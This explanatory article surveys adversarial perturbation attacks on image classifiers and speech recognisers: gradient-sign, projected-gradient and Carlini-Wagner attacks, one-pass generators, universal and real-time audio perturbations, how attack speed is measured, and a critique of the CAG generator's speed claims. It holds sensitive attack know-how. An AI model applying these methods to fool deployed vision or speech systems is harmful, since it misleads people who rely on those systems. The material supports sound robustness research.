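# Real-time and low-cost adversarial attack generators: speed, transferability and robustness in image and audio attacks

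## What adversarial perturbations are and why computing them can be slow

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The input may be a photograph, a frame from a car's camera or a speech recording. A person usually doesn't notice the change to a photograph, but the model misclassifies the altered image.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first described the effect in deep neural networks. They took photographs that AlexNet, an image classifier, recognised correctly and computed a faint change to each that made AlexNet label it an ostrich. Random noise is far less effective. On images of handwritten digits, a classifier was still right 51% of the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable. Its accuracy fell to 0% with computed perturbations about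 a sixteenth as strong.

Szegedy and colleagues solved a separate optimisation problem to find the perturbation for each image. Most strong attacks since then have also been iterative, meaning that they optimise each perturbation separately over repeated rounds of calculation. An attacker can wait for these calculations when the target is a stored photograph, but they are too slow for attacking speech while someone is still talking.

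### Goals, budgets and access

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong answer, called the target class. This is much harder because, with 1,000 categories, an untargeted attack has 999 ways to succeed and a targeted attack has one. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack succeeds.

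An attack that could replace the whole image would always succeed, so researchers set a perturbation budget, the largest change they allow. For images, the budget is usually a limit on a norm of the change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets each colour value change by at most 8 on its scale of 0 to 255. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the L0 norm counts the altered pixels. Carlini and Wagner used all three in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) and cautioned that none perfectly measures what people perceive as similar. For sound, the budget is often a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the speech with the power of the perturbation. At 20 decibels, the speech has 100 times the power of the perturbation.

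The attacker's knowledge of the victim model, the model the attack is meant to fool, matters as much as the budget. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's parameters and so can compute its gradients, which measure how fast the model's error changes with each input value. In the black-box setting, the attacker has neither. Some black-box attacks send the victim model many trial inputs and learn from its outputs, but *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 black-box attacks, points out that an attacker may have no chance to do so. The alternative is to compute the perturbation using a surrogate model, one that the attacker holds.

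Surrogates are useful only because of transferability, which means that a perturbation made with one model often fools a model that played no part in making it. How often this happens varies widely. When Szegedy and colleagues tried perturbations from one digit classifier on another, the second classifier's error rate ranged from 2% to 87.1%, and the highest figure came from two linear classifiers that differed only in a training setting. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines one measure of transferability, the fooling rate Q/P, where P is the number of perturbed inputs that fool the surrogate and Q is the number of those that also fool the victim model. If 80 of 100 perturbed images fool the surrogate and 40 of those 80 also fool the victim, the fooling rate is 50%, although only 40 of the 100 images are known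 to fool the victim.

### One gradient step

The cheapest of the standard attacks needs a single gradient. Let x be the input, y its correct label and L(x, y) the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

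Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the sign function reduces each gradient value to +1 or −1. Every pixel moves by the full L∞ budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. A targeted version uses the loss for the target class and subtracts the step instead of adding it. The attack needs one forward pass to compute the model's output and loss, and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

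Suppose a classifier with two features computes the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.2 and assigns class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. The input (0.6, 0.4) belongs to class A and has a score of 1.2 − 1.2 + 0.2 = 0.2, so the classifier is right. With the logistic loss, ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), the gradient at this input is about (−0.90, 1.35), whose signs are (−1, +1). Moving each feature by ε = 0.1 in the direction of its sign gives (0.5, 0.5). The new score is 1.0 − 1.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, so the classifier now assigns class B. Adding 0.1 to both features, a change of the same L∞ size, would have lowered the score only to 0.1 and left the input in class A.

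The score fell by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Images are so vulnerable to attack because they have many pixels, and changes too small to notice add up across them. A small image of a digit has 784 pixels, so with one feature per pixel and the same average weight, the same step would shift the score by 196. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave in much this linear way.

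For a linear classifier the step is exact, meaning that no other change within the budget does more damage. For a deep network it is an approximation, and its accuracy is somewhat disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its perturbed version do not lie in the same linear region of the network, and that the network is less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. Carlini and Wagner measured the score of the target class along the straight line from an image to its perturbed version and found it mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, since a path may cross many linear regions whose slopes differ little. For an attacker, the slope at the starting point is informative but not reliable, and computing it again after a step might help.

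### Many clipped steps

Projected gradient descent takes that second look, and then many more. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it a standard test of robustness. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

where α is a step size smaller than ε, and Π clips the result so that no value strays more than ε from the original. In the two-feature example these extra steps would gain nothing, because the gradient points the same way everywhere and the attack ends in the same corner, (0.5, 0.5). They help when the gradient changes direction along the way.

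Each step requires one forward and one backward pass. Mądry and colleagues measured the effect of taking more steps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using a network they had trained on perturbed images to make it resistant. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Under a budget of 8/255, one gradient-sign step lowered accuracy to 56.1%, seven steps to 50.0% and twenty steps to 45.8%, so a single step caused most of the drop. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, replacing one 40-step run with 100-step runs from 20 random starts took fifty times as much computation and lowered a resistant network's accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%.

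### Optimisation with a search over a constant

Both of those methods fix a budget and do as much damage as they can inside it. The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that produces the target class t. In its L2 form it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

The first term is the squared size of the perturbation δ. In the second, Zᵢ is the model's raw score for class i before it turns scores into probabilities, and f is positive whenever some other class outscores the target class. The constant κ sets how far the target class must outscore every other class, and Carlini and Wagner set it to zero. They also wrote each pixel of the perturbed image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimised over w, which keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 without clipping.

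The slow part is choosing c, which balances the two terms. If c is too small, the perturbation stays tiny and the attack fails. If it is too large, the attack succeeds but changes the input more than necessary. Nobody knows the right value for an input beforehand, so the attack repeats the whole optimisation for a series of values to find the smallest c that works. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c when they compared versions of the attack, and ran 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser for each. Most images needed fewer steps, since Adam came within 5% of the best result in 1,000 steps 92% of the time.

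| Attack and setting | Gradient steps per input | Forward and backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 1 | 2 |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps (Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10) | 20 | 40 |
| Projected gradient descent, 100 steps from each of 20 starts (Mądry and colleagues, MNIST) | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 10,000 steps for each of 20 constants (Carlini and Wagner) | 200,000 | 400,000 |

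If one pass took five milliseconds, these four rows would take 10 milliseconds, 0.2 seconds, 20 seconds and 33 minutes. More hardware does not remove the delay for a single input, because each gradient depends on where the previous step ended. In practice, researchers often cap the computation. In *AttackBench*, a benchmark of 102 attack implementations, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) allowed each attack 2,000 passes per input, enough for 1,000 ordinary steps, and had to cut down the Carlini-Wagner search to fit.

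### Moving the computation out of the attack

There are two ways to avoid optimising for each input, and both do the work beforehand.

A one-pass generator is a neural network that computes a perturbation for an input in a single forward pass. The attacker trains it on many examples, adding each perturbation to its input, feeding the sum to a white-box victim or surrogate model, and adjusting the generator's weights until its perturbations tend to produce the wanted error. Xie, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model*, trained one for audio. Its loss, much like Carlini and Wagner's, has one term that penalizes missing the target class and another that penalizes large perturbations. Training still takes gradient steps, but the attacker does it once and can then use the generator on every later input. During an attack, the generator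 needs the input but no gradients from any model.

A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern, computed in advance from a collection of examples, that the attacker adds to any input. It requires no computation when the input arrives, so an audio perturbation can already be playing before the speaker has chosen the next word. However, the pattern is not adjusted to the particular image or sentence. Xie and colleagues reported that the universal audio perturbations available in 2020 typically performed much worse than perturbations fitted to each input, and that some worked only for untargeted attacks.

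### Who needs a fast attack

Many attackers don't need faster methods. Carlini and Wagner judged every attack they tested fast enough for a real adversary because none took more than a few minutes on any input. That judgment is hard to dispute when the attacker is altering a stored photograph.

Slow computation is a problem when the input is live. Xie and colleagues write that one well-made audio perturbation can take anywhere from seconds to hours to compute. They argue that an attacker may not be able to record the victim, compute the perturbation and play it back later, because the attacker may get few chances to come near the victim and may have to do all three on the spot, perhaps with a phone. This is a scenario, not a documented case. Their stronger argument is that speech arrives in order, so an attack on a sentence in progress cannot use the part that the speaker has not yet said,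 a limit that faster optimisation alone does not remove.

People who want to prevent software from transcribing their speech face the same time constraint. Here the speaker adds the perturbation, and the transcription software is the victim model. If the perturbation is ready two seconds late, whatever the speaker said in those two seconds is unprotected.

Slow attacks are also a problem for people who attack models to test or strengthen them, because they need to perturb many images. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the slow optimisation method of 2013 had made it difficult to experiment with training on perturbed images, and offered their one-step method partly as a remedy. Mądry and colleagues used seven gradient steps per image while training their CIFAR-10 network, which added seven forward and backward passes each time the network trained on an image. When evaluating attacks, Cinà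 and colleagues used only 5,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and left out some of the weaker implementations to reduce the computing load.

### What speed might cost

A faster attack may give up transferability to unseen models, or robustness, which here means the perturbation's ability to keep working when the victim model has a defence. The crudest shortcut, a single gradient-sign step, can fail even with white-box access to an undefended model. Carlini and Wagner tested it on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. In untargeted attacks, the single step succeeded on every image, with changes no larger than those of the iterative version. When the target class was chosen at random, the single step succeeded 2% of the time and the iterative version 99%.

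More computation on a surrogate model does not always make an attack more successful against the victim model. Mądry and colleagues also attacked their CIFAR-10 network with perturbations computed on an independently trained copy. One step left the network 67.0% accurate and seven steps left it 64.2% accurate, a gap of 2.8 points, compared with 6.1 points with white-box access. A 30-step attack using Carlini and Wagner's loss did the most damage of the three with white-box access, leaving 46.8% accuracy, but the least by transfer, leaving 78.7%. The loss function changed along with the number of steps, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of speed.

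In early tests against defensive distillation, a training method meant to block attacks, Carlini and Wagner's slow attack succeeded on every image, while the fast gradient sign method failed. But several other slow attacks also failed, and Szegedy and colleagues' optimiser stopped failing once Carlini and Wagner gave it a better loss function. In that case at least, the choice of loss function mattered more than the time spent optimising it.

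## How the speed and cost of an attack are measured

Researchers use the word "speed" for at least seven quantities. An attack can be fast by one measure and slow by another, so a claim that one attack is 100 times as fast as another means little unless the reader knows which quantity was measured.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Time from the arrival of one input until its perturbation is ready | Work done before the input arrived |
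| Throughput | Inputs attacked per second, often in batches | How long any single input waits |
| Iterations | Rounds of optimisation per input | How much work each round takes |
| Queries | Inputs sent to the victim model | Computation on the attacker's own machine |
| Training cost | Computation spent on a generator before its first use | The cost of each later use |
| Memory | Space needed on the graphics processor (GPU) | Time |
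| Real-time factor | Computing time divided by the duration of the audio | How long the attacker must listen first |

The word "query" has two meanings in this literature. Suya and colleagues use it for a request to the victim model, and each request may cost money or expose the attacker. Cinà and colleagues use it for any forward or backward pass, even when the attacker runs the model on their own machine. Their limit of 2,000 queries is therefore a limit on computation, whereas in a paper on black-box attacks it would usually mean 2,000 requests to the victim model.

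Memory affects speed mainly by limiting how many inputs fit on the GPU at once. Suya and colleagues used a GPU with 11 gigabytes of memory and processed five images at a time so that their most memory-intensive attack would fit.

### How batching changes a speed-up

A GPU does many calculations in parallel, and a single small image leaves much of it idle. Processing 100 images together therefore takes far less than 100 times as long as processing one. The following numbers are invented.

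| Attack | One image alone | Batch of 100 images | Time per image in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass generator | 5 ms | 50 ms | 0.5 ms |
| Iterative attack | 200 ms | 2,000 ms | 20 ms |

The generator is 40 times as fast as the iterative attack when both process one image at a time or both use batches. Timing the generator in batches and the iterative attack on single images raises the measured speed-up to 200/0.5 = 400, even though neither attack has changed.

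Batching saves time for an attacker with a folder of stored photographs, but it adds delay with a live camera. At 25 frames per second, the attacker waits about four seconds for 100 frames to arrive, and the batch then takes 50 milliseconds to process, compared with 5 milliseconds for a single image.

The real-time factor has the same weakness. According to *Real-Time Streamable Generative Speech Restoration with Flow Matching* (Welker, Lay and colleagues, 2025), a paper on cleaning up damaged speech, researchers often measure it on a whole recording, and the result may severely underestimate the figure for streaming. The GPU can process all parts of a whole recording in parallel, whereas a live stream delivers small pieces one by one. *Real-Time Streaming Mel Vocoding with Generative Flow Matching* (2025) defines the factor more strictly, as the time needed to process one short frame of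 sound divided by the time until the next frame is due. If frames arrive every 16 milliseconds and each takes 12 to process, the real-time factor is 0.75 and the system keeps up.

### Counting iterations and passes

Counting an attack's iterations gives the same result on every machine, unlike timing it. But iterations differ in how much computation they require. Some attacks need two passes per iteration, while others restart several times or search for good settings inside each iteration. Cinà and colleagues therefore set their limit in forward and backward passes.

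The number of passes doesn't capture all of an attack's computation. *PDPGD* (2021), which introduced an iterative image attack, notes that an iteration may include other computationally heavy operations, and it reports running time measured on equivalent hardware as well as the number of passes. FAB, one of the attacks it was compared with, needed only 100 iterations but had to compute several gradients in each.

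The number of passes an attack uses also depends on its stopping rule. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation* (2022) compared attacks on models that label every pixel of an image. Three of the attacks used their full allowance of 500 forward and 500 backward passes. Only DAG stopped early, averaging 63 or 155 forward passes depending on one setting. Such an average depends on how easy the images are to attack, so it may not hold for a harder victim model.

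Measured time includes all of this, but it also depends on things unrelated to the attack, such as code quality and other jobs on the machine. The same 2022 paper warns that its running times vary because the experiments shared a computing cluster. Suya and colleagues avoided that problem by running one experiment at a time on a single machine, which was slow but made the timings comparable.

### Comparing attacks at equal running time

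Suya and colleagues argue that papers on transfer attacks, which rely on surrogate models, are wrong to compare attacks at the same number of iterations, usually 10 for untargeted attacks. An attacker has no reason to keep to such a limit and will run more iterations if they raise the attack success rate. If time is short, the attacker will choose whichever attack achieves the most in the time available.

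To test how much this matters, they assembled 20 transfer attacks, all extensions of an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method, and plotted 11 that covered a wide range of running times. They computed the perturbations on four surrogate image classifiers together, with an L∞ budget of 16/255, and used 100 ImageNet images that every victim model classified correctly. The main comparison used targeted attacks against DenseNet201, an ImageNet classifier. Each attack ran first for 100 iterations, instead of the 40 that Suya and colleagues took as standard for targeted attacks, and then for 30 minutes per batch of five images.

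The ranking of three attacks changed when they were compared at equal time instead of equal iterations. At equal iterations, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM, which steadies each gradient with information from different regions of the image, and about as well as Admix-FGSM, which mixes patches of other images into the input. But MIDI-FGSM runs nearly twice as many iterations as SMI-FGSM in the same time, and at equal time it did better than SMI-FGSM and much better than Admix-FGSM. Given enough iterations, MIDI-FGSM's attack success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, in less time than Admix-FGSM took to run 40 iterations.

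The experiment used only 100 images, so each image counts for one percentage point. The small gap between MIDI-FGSM and SMI-FGSM at equal iterations could therefore be chance, but a rise of about 60 points could not. The experiment is strong evidence that testing an attack at a fixed number of iterations can miss most of what it is capable of, and weaker evidence about which of two similar attacks is better.

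Running an attack for longer does not always make it more successful. Against a victim model trained to resist perturbations, the success rate of one untargeted attack peaked at around ten iterations, although the loss on the surrogates kept improving for the attacker. An attacker without access to the victim cannot detect that peak. Stopping as soon as the perturbation fools the surrogates does not solve this, because in these experiments the surrogates were fooled almost immediately, while the success rate against the victim was still low.

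None of the 20 attacks was a one-pass generator, which would have needed almost none of the 30 minutes. Few iterative attacks would finish within a limit of 50 milliseconds. The time limit can therefore determine which kind of attack performs best, and Suya and colleagues say the limit should be based on a realistic account of what the attacker needs.

Suya and colleagues found a similar reversal among attacks that query the victim model. They compared Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each query using a statistical model of the earlier answers, with RayS, a search that needs little computation. In untargeted attacks on Inception v3 where the victim revealed only its chosen label, Bayesian optimisation succeeded more often for the same small number of queries. RayS did significantly better when they plotted success against running time on the attacker's machine. Bayesian optimisation also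 needs more memory as the attack proceeds, because its statistical model includes a matrix that grows with the number of queries. Which method ranks higher therefore depends on whether the attacker is charged for queries or for computing time.

### Training cost and the break-even point

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks on systems that learn by trial and error. It separates attacks that optimise for every input from those that optimise once, during training. Whether a trained generator saves computation overall depends on how many inputs the attacker has.

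Let T be the training time, g the time the generator takes per input and i the time an iterative attack takes per input. For N inputs, the iterative attack takes N·i in total and the generator takes T + N·g. The two are equal at

N = T / (i − g)

and beyond that number the generator is cheaper. If g is not smaller than i, the generator never catches up.

In a hypothetical example, training a generator takes ten hours (36,000 seconds), after which it needs 0.01 seconds per image, while an iterative attack needs 2 seconds per image. Including training, the generator takes less total time once there are more than about 18,100 images (36,000/1.99). For 1,000 images, the iterative attack takes 33 minutes and the generator takes ten hours. For 100,000 images, the iterative attack takes almost 56 hours and the generator takes a little over ten.

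In this example the generator is 200 times as fast per image. Making it 2,000 times as fast, by cutting g to 0.001 seconds, would lower the break-even point only from 18,100 images to 18,000. Once g is small compared with i, speeding up the generator further hardly affects the total time. But if batching cut i, the iterative attack's time per image, to 0.2 seconds, the break-even point would rise to about 189,000 images. Training time matters just as much, and it may recur. An attacker who needs ten target classes must train ten generators if each can handle only one.

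This formula covers only total computation, so it does not apply to an attacker with a live deadline. Such an attacker cannot use an attack that takes two seconds per input, however few inputs there are, but may accept ten hours of computation beforehand.

### What GE-AdvGAN's clock includes

Papers on generators tend to report g and leave out T. In *GE-AdvGAN*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) are unusually open about leaving out T. Their method trains an image generator against a surrogate classifier, along with a second network trained to distinguish the perturbed images from the originals. They measure speed in frames per second, the number of images divided by the time taken to process them, and write that their timing "focuses solely on the interaction time" because the generator needs only one training session.

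On an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, GE-AdvGAN processed 2,217.7 images per second, while five attacks that compute gradients for each image processed between 1.3 and 13.4. GE-AdvGAN was thus about 165 times as fast as the fastest of the five and about 1,700 times as fast as the slowest. The speed comparison did not include AdvGAN, the earlier generator on which GE-AdvGAN builds, although the comparison of attack success rates did. The figures therefore show that a generator can be much faster than gradient attacks, but any one-pass generator might have the same advantage.

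At the frame rates Zhu and colleagues report, attacking their 1,000 test images would take about 769 seconds with the slowest of the five attacks, about 75 seconds with the fastest, and less than half a second with the generator. When training time is included, the generator takes less time than the slowest attack only if training takes less than about 13 minutes, and less time than the fastest only if training takes less than about 74 seconds.

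Training is unlikely to be that quick. It ran for 60 epochs, or passes through the training images, and in each epoch the method averaged the surrogate's gradients over ten altered copies of each image. That makes 600 surrogate gradients per training image, not counting the updates to the two networks, compared with 20 gradients per image for a 20-step iterative attack.

Leaving training out of the measurement is reasonable if an attacker will use the generator on millions of images or has to respond at once. It is misleading only when readers take the frame rate as a measure of all the computation the attack needs. The missing batch size is a more serious gap because latency depends on it. If the generator processed images one at a time, 2,217.7 images per second means a latency of 0.45 milliseconds. If it processed them in batches of 100, the latency for every image was about 45 milliseconds,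 the time needed for a whole batch.

### The delay that faster hardware cannot remove

The delay in attacking live audio includes more than computing time, because the attacker must receive some audio before processing it. Welker and colleagues define algorithmic latency as the latency a method would still have on infinitely fast hardware, and total latency as algorithmic latency plus processing time. Their speech-restoration system has an algorithmic latency of 32 milliseconds and a total latency of 48 milliseconds, so a faster processor could reduce only the 16 milliseconds of processing time.

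A system with a very low real-time factor can still have a substantial latency. *DarkStream* (2025) describes a system that disguises a speaker's voice during a conversation. Outside streaming mode, its models had a real-time factor of 0.004 or less, meaning that they processed speech at least 250 times as fast as it was spoken. In streaming mode, the delay was 84.3 milliseconds at best, mostly because the system collects sound in chunks of 60 milliseconds. The delay rose to 203 milliseconds when the system also waited for 140 milliseconds of later sound to improve accuracy.

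DarkStream can afford to wait, because it holds the voice back until the disguised version is ready. An attacker who plays a perturbation into a room cannot hold back the speaker. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this constraint as

r(t) = g(x(1), …, x(t − d − 1))

where x(1), x(2) and so on are the successive values of the sound wave, r(t) is the perturbation at moment t, g is the generator and d is the delay for computing and playing the result. Even if d is zero, the formula leaves out x(t), the very sound that the perturbation has to disturb. The generator must predict what would work. If the attacker starts early, there is little to base the prediction on, and if the attacker waits, there is less speech left to perturb.

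Computing speed still matters in this setting, up to a point. The audio that Gong and colleagues used has 16,000 values per second, too many for their generator to process one by one. They ran it every 0.01 seconds to choose the next 160 values together, which kept up with the stream but resulted in a 0.01-second delay.

*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attack with a longer wait. The attack transcribes the opening of a sentence, has a language model guess how it continues, and gives both to a generator. This processing takes 0.6 seconds on average and produces three seconds of perturbation, a real-time factor of 0.2, but the attack must first listen for one to four seconds. If it listens for two seconds, the perturbation can start at 2.6 seconds, or at 2.0 seconds on infinitely fast hardware. The attacker can shorten the wait by listening for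 less time and accepting a less informed guess, but only a universal perturbation avoids it altogether.

A faster generator does little to shorten an attack on live audio if most of the delay comes from waiting for the input. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026) reports a generator that takes under 7 milliseconds per sample, up to 18,900 times as fast as iterative methods such as Carlini and Wagner's, and presents it as well suited to attacking real-time streams. If a generator took 7 milliseconds and needed one second of sound as input, the perturbation would be ready 1.007 seconds after the sound began, and doubling the generator's speed would save only 3.5 milliseconds.

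### What a timing claim must state

- Which quantity it reports, and when the clock starts and stops.
- The batch size, which should be the same for both attacks in a comparison.
- The hardware, and whether other jobs were running on it.
- For an iterative attack, the number of iterations, the passes in each and the rule for stopping.
- The attack success rate reached in that time, with the perturbation budget and the victim model.
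- For a generator, the training time, and how many target classes one training run covers.
- The number of queries to the victim model, including any made during training.
- The peak memory.
- For live input, how much the attacker must receive before computing, and the delay in playing the result.

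## One image generator for every target class: CAG

Early image generators for targeted attacks needed a separately trained network for every target class. GAP (Generative Adversarial Perturbations), from 2018, would need 1,000 networks to cover ImageNet. *CAG* (Content-aware Adversarial Attack Generator), by Phan, Xie and colleagues (2020), replaced these with a single network that takes the target class as part of its input. The same group built the audio generator of Xie and colleagues.

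CAG's four claimed advantages are speed, low memory use, robustness to defences and transferability. Each comes from a different part of the design.

### What goes into the generator

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a photograph of a cat as a truck. CAG's input is a stack of planes, all as high and as wide as the photograph:

- three planes for the photograph's red, green and blue values
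- one plane that stands for the true class, cat
- one plane that stands for the target class, truck
- one plane that marks where in the photograph a classifier finds the cat

For a CIFAR-10 image the stack measures 32 × 32 × 6, and for an ImageNet image 224 × 224 × 6.

The two class planes come from an embedding layer, a table of numbers that training adjusts along with the network's weights. The table holds one plane per class, which stays the same for every photograph. The planes start out random. When Phan and colleagues plotted the ten CIFAR-10 planes in two dimensions after 500 epochs of training, similar classes lay close together: car and truck, horse and deer, dog and cat. This suggests that the planes had come to encode information about the classes, although a plot of ten points is weak evidence.

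The last plane is a class activation map, a heat map of the regions that count most towards a given class. ResNet-18, a small image classifier, computed the maps in all the experiments. Computing a map requires a forward pass through that classifier but no gradient.

Phan and colleagues included the map with defences in mind. Some defences alter the background more than the object, because altering the object could cause errors. An attack that works through the object might therefore survive these defences.

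The attacker must also know the image's true class, which the dataset provided in the experiments. With a live camera, the attacker would have to get it from a classifier, and the ResNet-18 used for CIFAR-10 misclassified 6.5% of unaltered images.

### From the network's output to the perturbed image

The network is a U-Net. It shrinks its input over several layers, so that each value summarises a larger region, and then enlarges the result to full size again. Shortcuts carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. The output δ has the same shape as the photograph, and during training it goes through three operations:

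1. Dropout sets each value of δ to zero with probability p.
2. Scaling multiplies δ by a constant so that its L2 norm is exactly 0.1.
3. CAG adds δ to the photograph and clips any value that falls outside the valid range.

CAG does not use dropout during an attack. Xie and colleagues penalised large perturbations in the loss for audio, but CAG does not need this penalty because the scaling gives every perturbation the same size.

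The perturbation is scaled after dropout, so dropout does not weaken it. With p = 0.3 and values of similar size, scaling enlarges the surviving 70% by a factor of 1/√0.7, or about 1.2. Because a different random part of the pattern survives each time, the generator cannot rely on a few pixels to fool the classifier.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks*, give a reason why this kind of training might help with unseen models. Classifiers focus on different parts of an object, so a perturbation that leaves out some features of the target class may lack those a particular victim model needs. For example, when the researchers hid the buttons on a picture of a trench coat, ResNet-152 labelled it a lab coat. Their generator randomly masks its output during training, so that what remains must still contain the complete features of the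 target class.

Phan and colleagues never define what a norm of 0.1 means, but it is very unlikely to be the ordinary Euclidean length with pixel values from 0 to 1. Under that reading, the typical change to each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values would be 0.1/√3072 ≈ 0.0018, less than half a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. For an ImageNet image it would be about a fifteenth of a step, and rounding to whole pixel values would erase nearly all of it. Yet CAG's perturbations still worked after the images were cut to 3 bits per colour value.

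If 0.1 is instead the root-mean-square change per value, the typical change is about 25/255, well above the L∞ budget of 16/255 that Suya and colleagues used. The 0.1 could also be a fraction of the image's norm. The attack success rates below are therefore hard to compare with those from other papers, although comparisons at equal norm within the CAG paper are meaningful.

### The two-part loss

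Let x be the photograph, i its true class, t the target class, x′ the perturbed photograph and F the classifier. The training loss is

Loss = CrossEntropy(t, F(x′)) + β · ‖CAM(x, i) − CAM(x′, t)‖²

where CAM(x, i) is the class activation map of x for class i. The cross-entropy is −ln q, where q is the probability that the classifier gives to the target class. It is 2.3 when q is 10% and about 0.1 when q is 90%.

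The other term compares a map of where the classifier finds the cat in the original photograph with a map of where it finds the truck in the perturbed one. The term is small when the two places match. Its weight β is 3 in all experiments because higher values could reduce the attack success rate.

The map term controls where the classifier finds evidence for the target class. Phan and colleagues say this confines the perturbation to the object, but the loss doesn't guarantee it, because no step in the algorithm removes perturbation from the background. In their example images, the maps for CAG's perturbed photographs resemble the original maps, as expected from a generator trained to keep them similar, while projected gradient descent and GAP shift the maps. They report no version of CAG trained without the map term, so its contribution to any of the results is unknown.

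For each training image, CAG picks a random wrong class as the target, computes the loss and updates both the U-Net and the embedding layer. Training lasted 500 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet.

### Storing one generator instead of a thousand

The embedding layer for ImageNet holds 224 × 224 × 1,000 = 50,176,000 numbers. At four bytes each, they take up about 191.4 MB, counting 1,048,576 bytes to the megabyte. Phan and colleagues give 192 MB. The U-Net's weights add 30 MB, bringing the total to 222 MB. A thousand separate generators of 30 MB each would need about 30 GB, 135 times as much.

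CAG takes less space than separate generators only if the attacker wants eight or more target classes. For five classes, separate generators take 150 MB and CAG takes 222 MB. CAG looks up a plane for the true class as well as the target class, so even an attacker with a single target needs all 1,000 planes if the photographs can show anything.

These figures are for storage. A single attack uses only the U-Net and two planes, about 30.4 MB, which is nearly the same as one separate generator. The full-size planes, one for each class, take up 86% of the 222 MB. With 512 numbers per class instead, the embedding layer would shrink to about 2 MB.

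Training a separate generator for each class is a bigger obstacle than storing them. The 30 GB fits on an ordinary disk, but Phan and colleagues did not have the resources to train 1,000 GAP generators for their comparison, so they trained five for each of two architectures. *Dual-Flow* (2025) likewise identifies excessive training overhead as the limitation of single-target generators when an attacker has many target classes. CAG's training time is not reported either, so how much time it saves is unknown.

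### Testing the 500-fold speed-up

The timing experiment used CIFAR-10 and white-box access to a ResNet-18 classifier, with a random wrong class as the target for each image. All attacks ran on an Nvidia Tesla V100. The last column below is the total time divided by the number of images.

| Attack | Images | Attack success rate | L2 norm | Total time | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative fast gradient sign method | 10,000 | 99.53% | 0.106 | 13 min 24 s | 80.4 ms |
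| Projected gradient descent | 10,000 | 99.56% | 0.106 | 12 min 56 s | 77.6 ms |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1,000 | 99.85% | 0.009 | over 10 h | over 36 s |
| CAG | 10,000 | 97.29% | 0.100 | 1.44 s | 0.144 ms |

CAG was 539 times as fast as projected gradient descent, with a success rate about two percentage points lower. The Carlini-Wagner row is less certain because a rate of 99.85% cannot come from a single run on 1,000 images, where each image counts for 0.1 percentage points.

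Projected gradient descent ran for at most 50 iterations, so each iteration took at least 77.6/50 = 1.55 milliseconds, almost eleven times as long as CAG's whole pass. Each iteration needs two passes through ResNet-18, while CAG needs one pass through the U-Net and, unless the maps are computed beforehand, another through ResNet-18. A gap this large would be surprising if the GPU had processed both attacks in the same way.

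Batching is the likely explanation for the 539-fold gap. Phan and colleagues ran the iterative attacks with Foolbox, a library of attacks, and do not give its version or any batch size. Each call takes one image and one label in Foolbox's older documentation, *Gradient-based attacks*. Version 2.0 added attacks on whole batches and kept the old ones available, according to the Foolbox changelog. Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), who develop the library, acknowledge in *Foolbox Native* that the original worked with many machine-learning frameworks "at the expense of performance", and they rewrote every attack for version 3. If the baselines ran one image at a time in an early version while CAG ran in large batches, much of the gap comes from the software.

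Foolbox's default settings also affect the timing. An attack normally stops as soon as it succeeds, and with a budget of 0.1 and steps of 0.035, three steps are enough to reach the limit. Many images may therefore have needed far fewer than 50 iterations, which would mean that each iteration took longer than 1.55 milliseconds. By default, Foolbox also repeats the attack in a 20-step search for the smallest budget that works. This search was probably off, because the norms were 0.106 and the search would likely have found much smaller perturbations, as Carlini-Wagner did. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, ask users to report the version number and every non-default setting because these details change the results.

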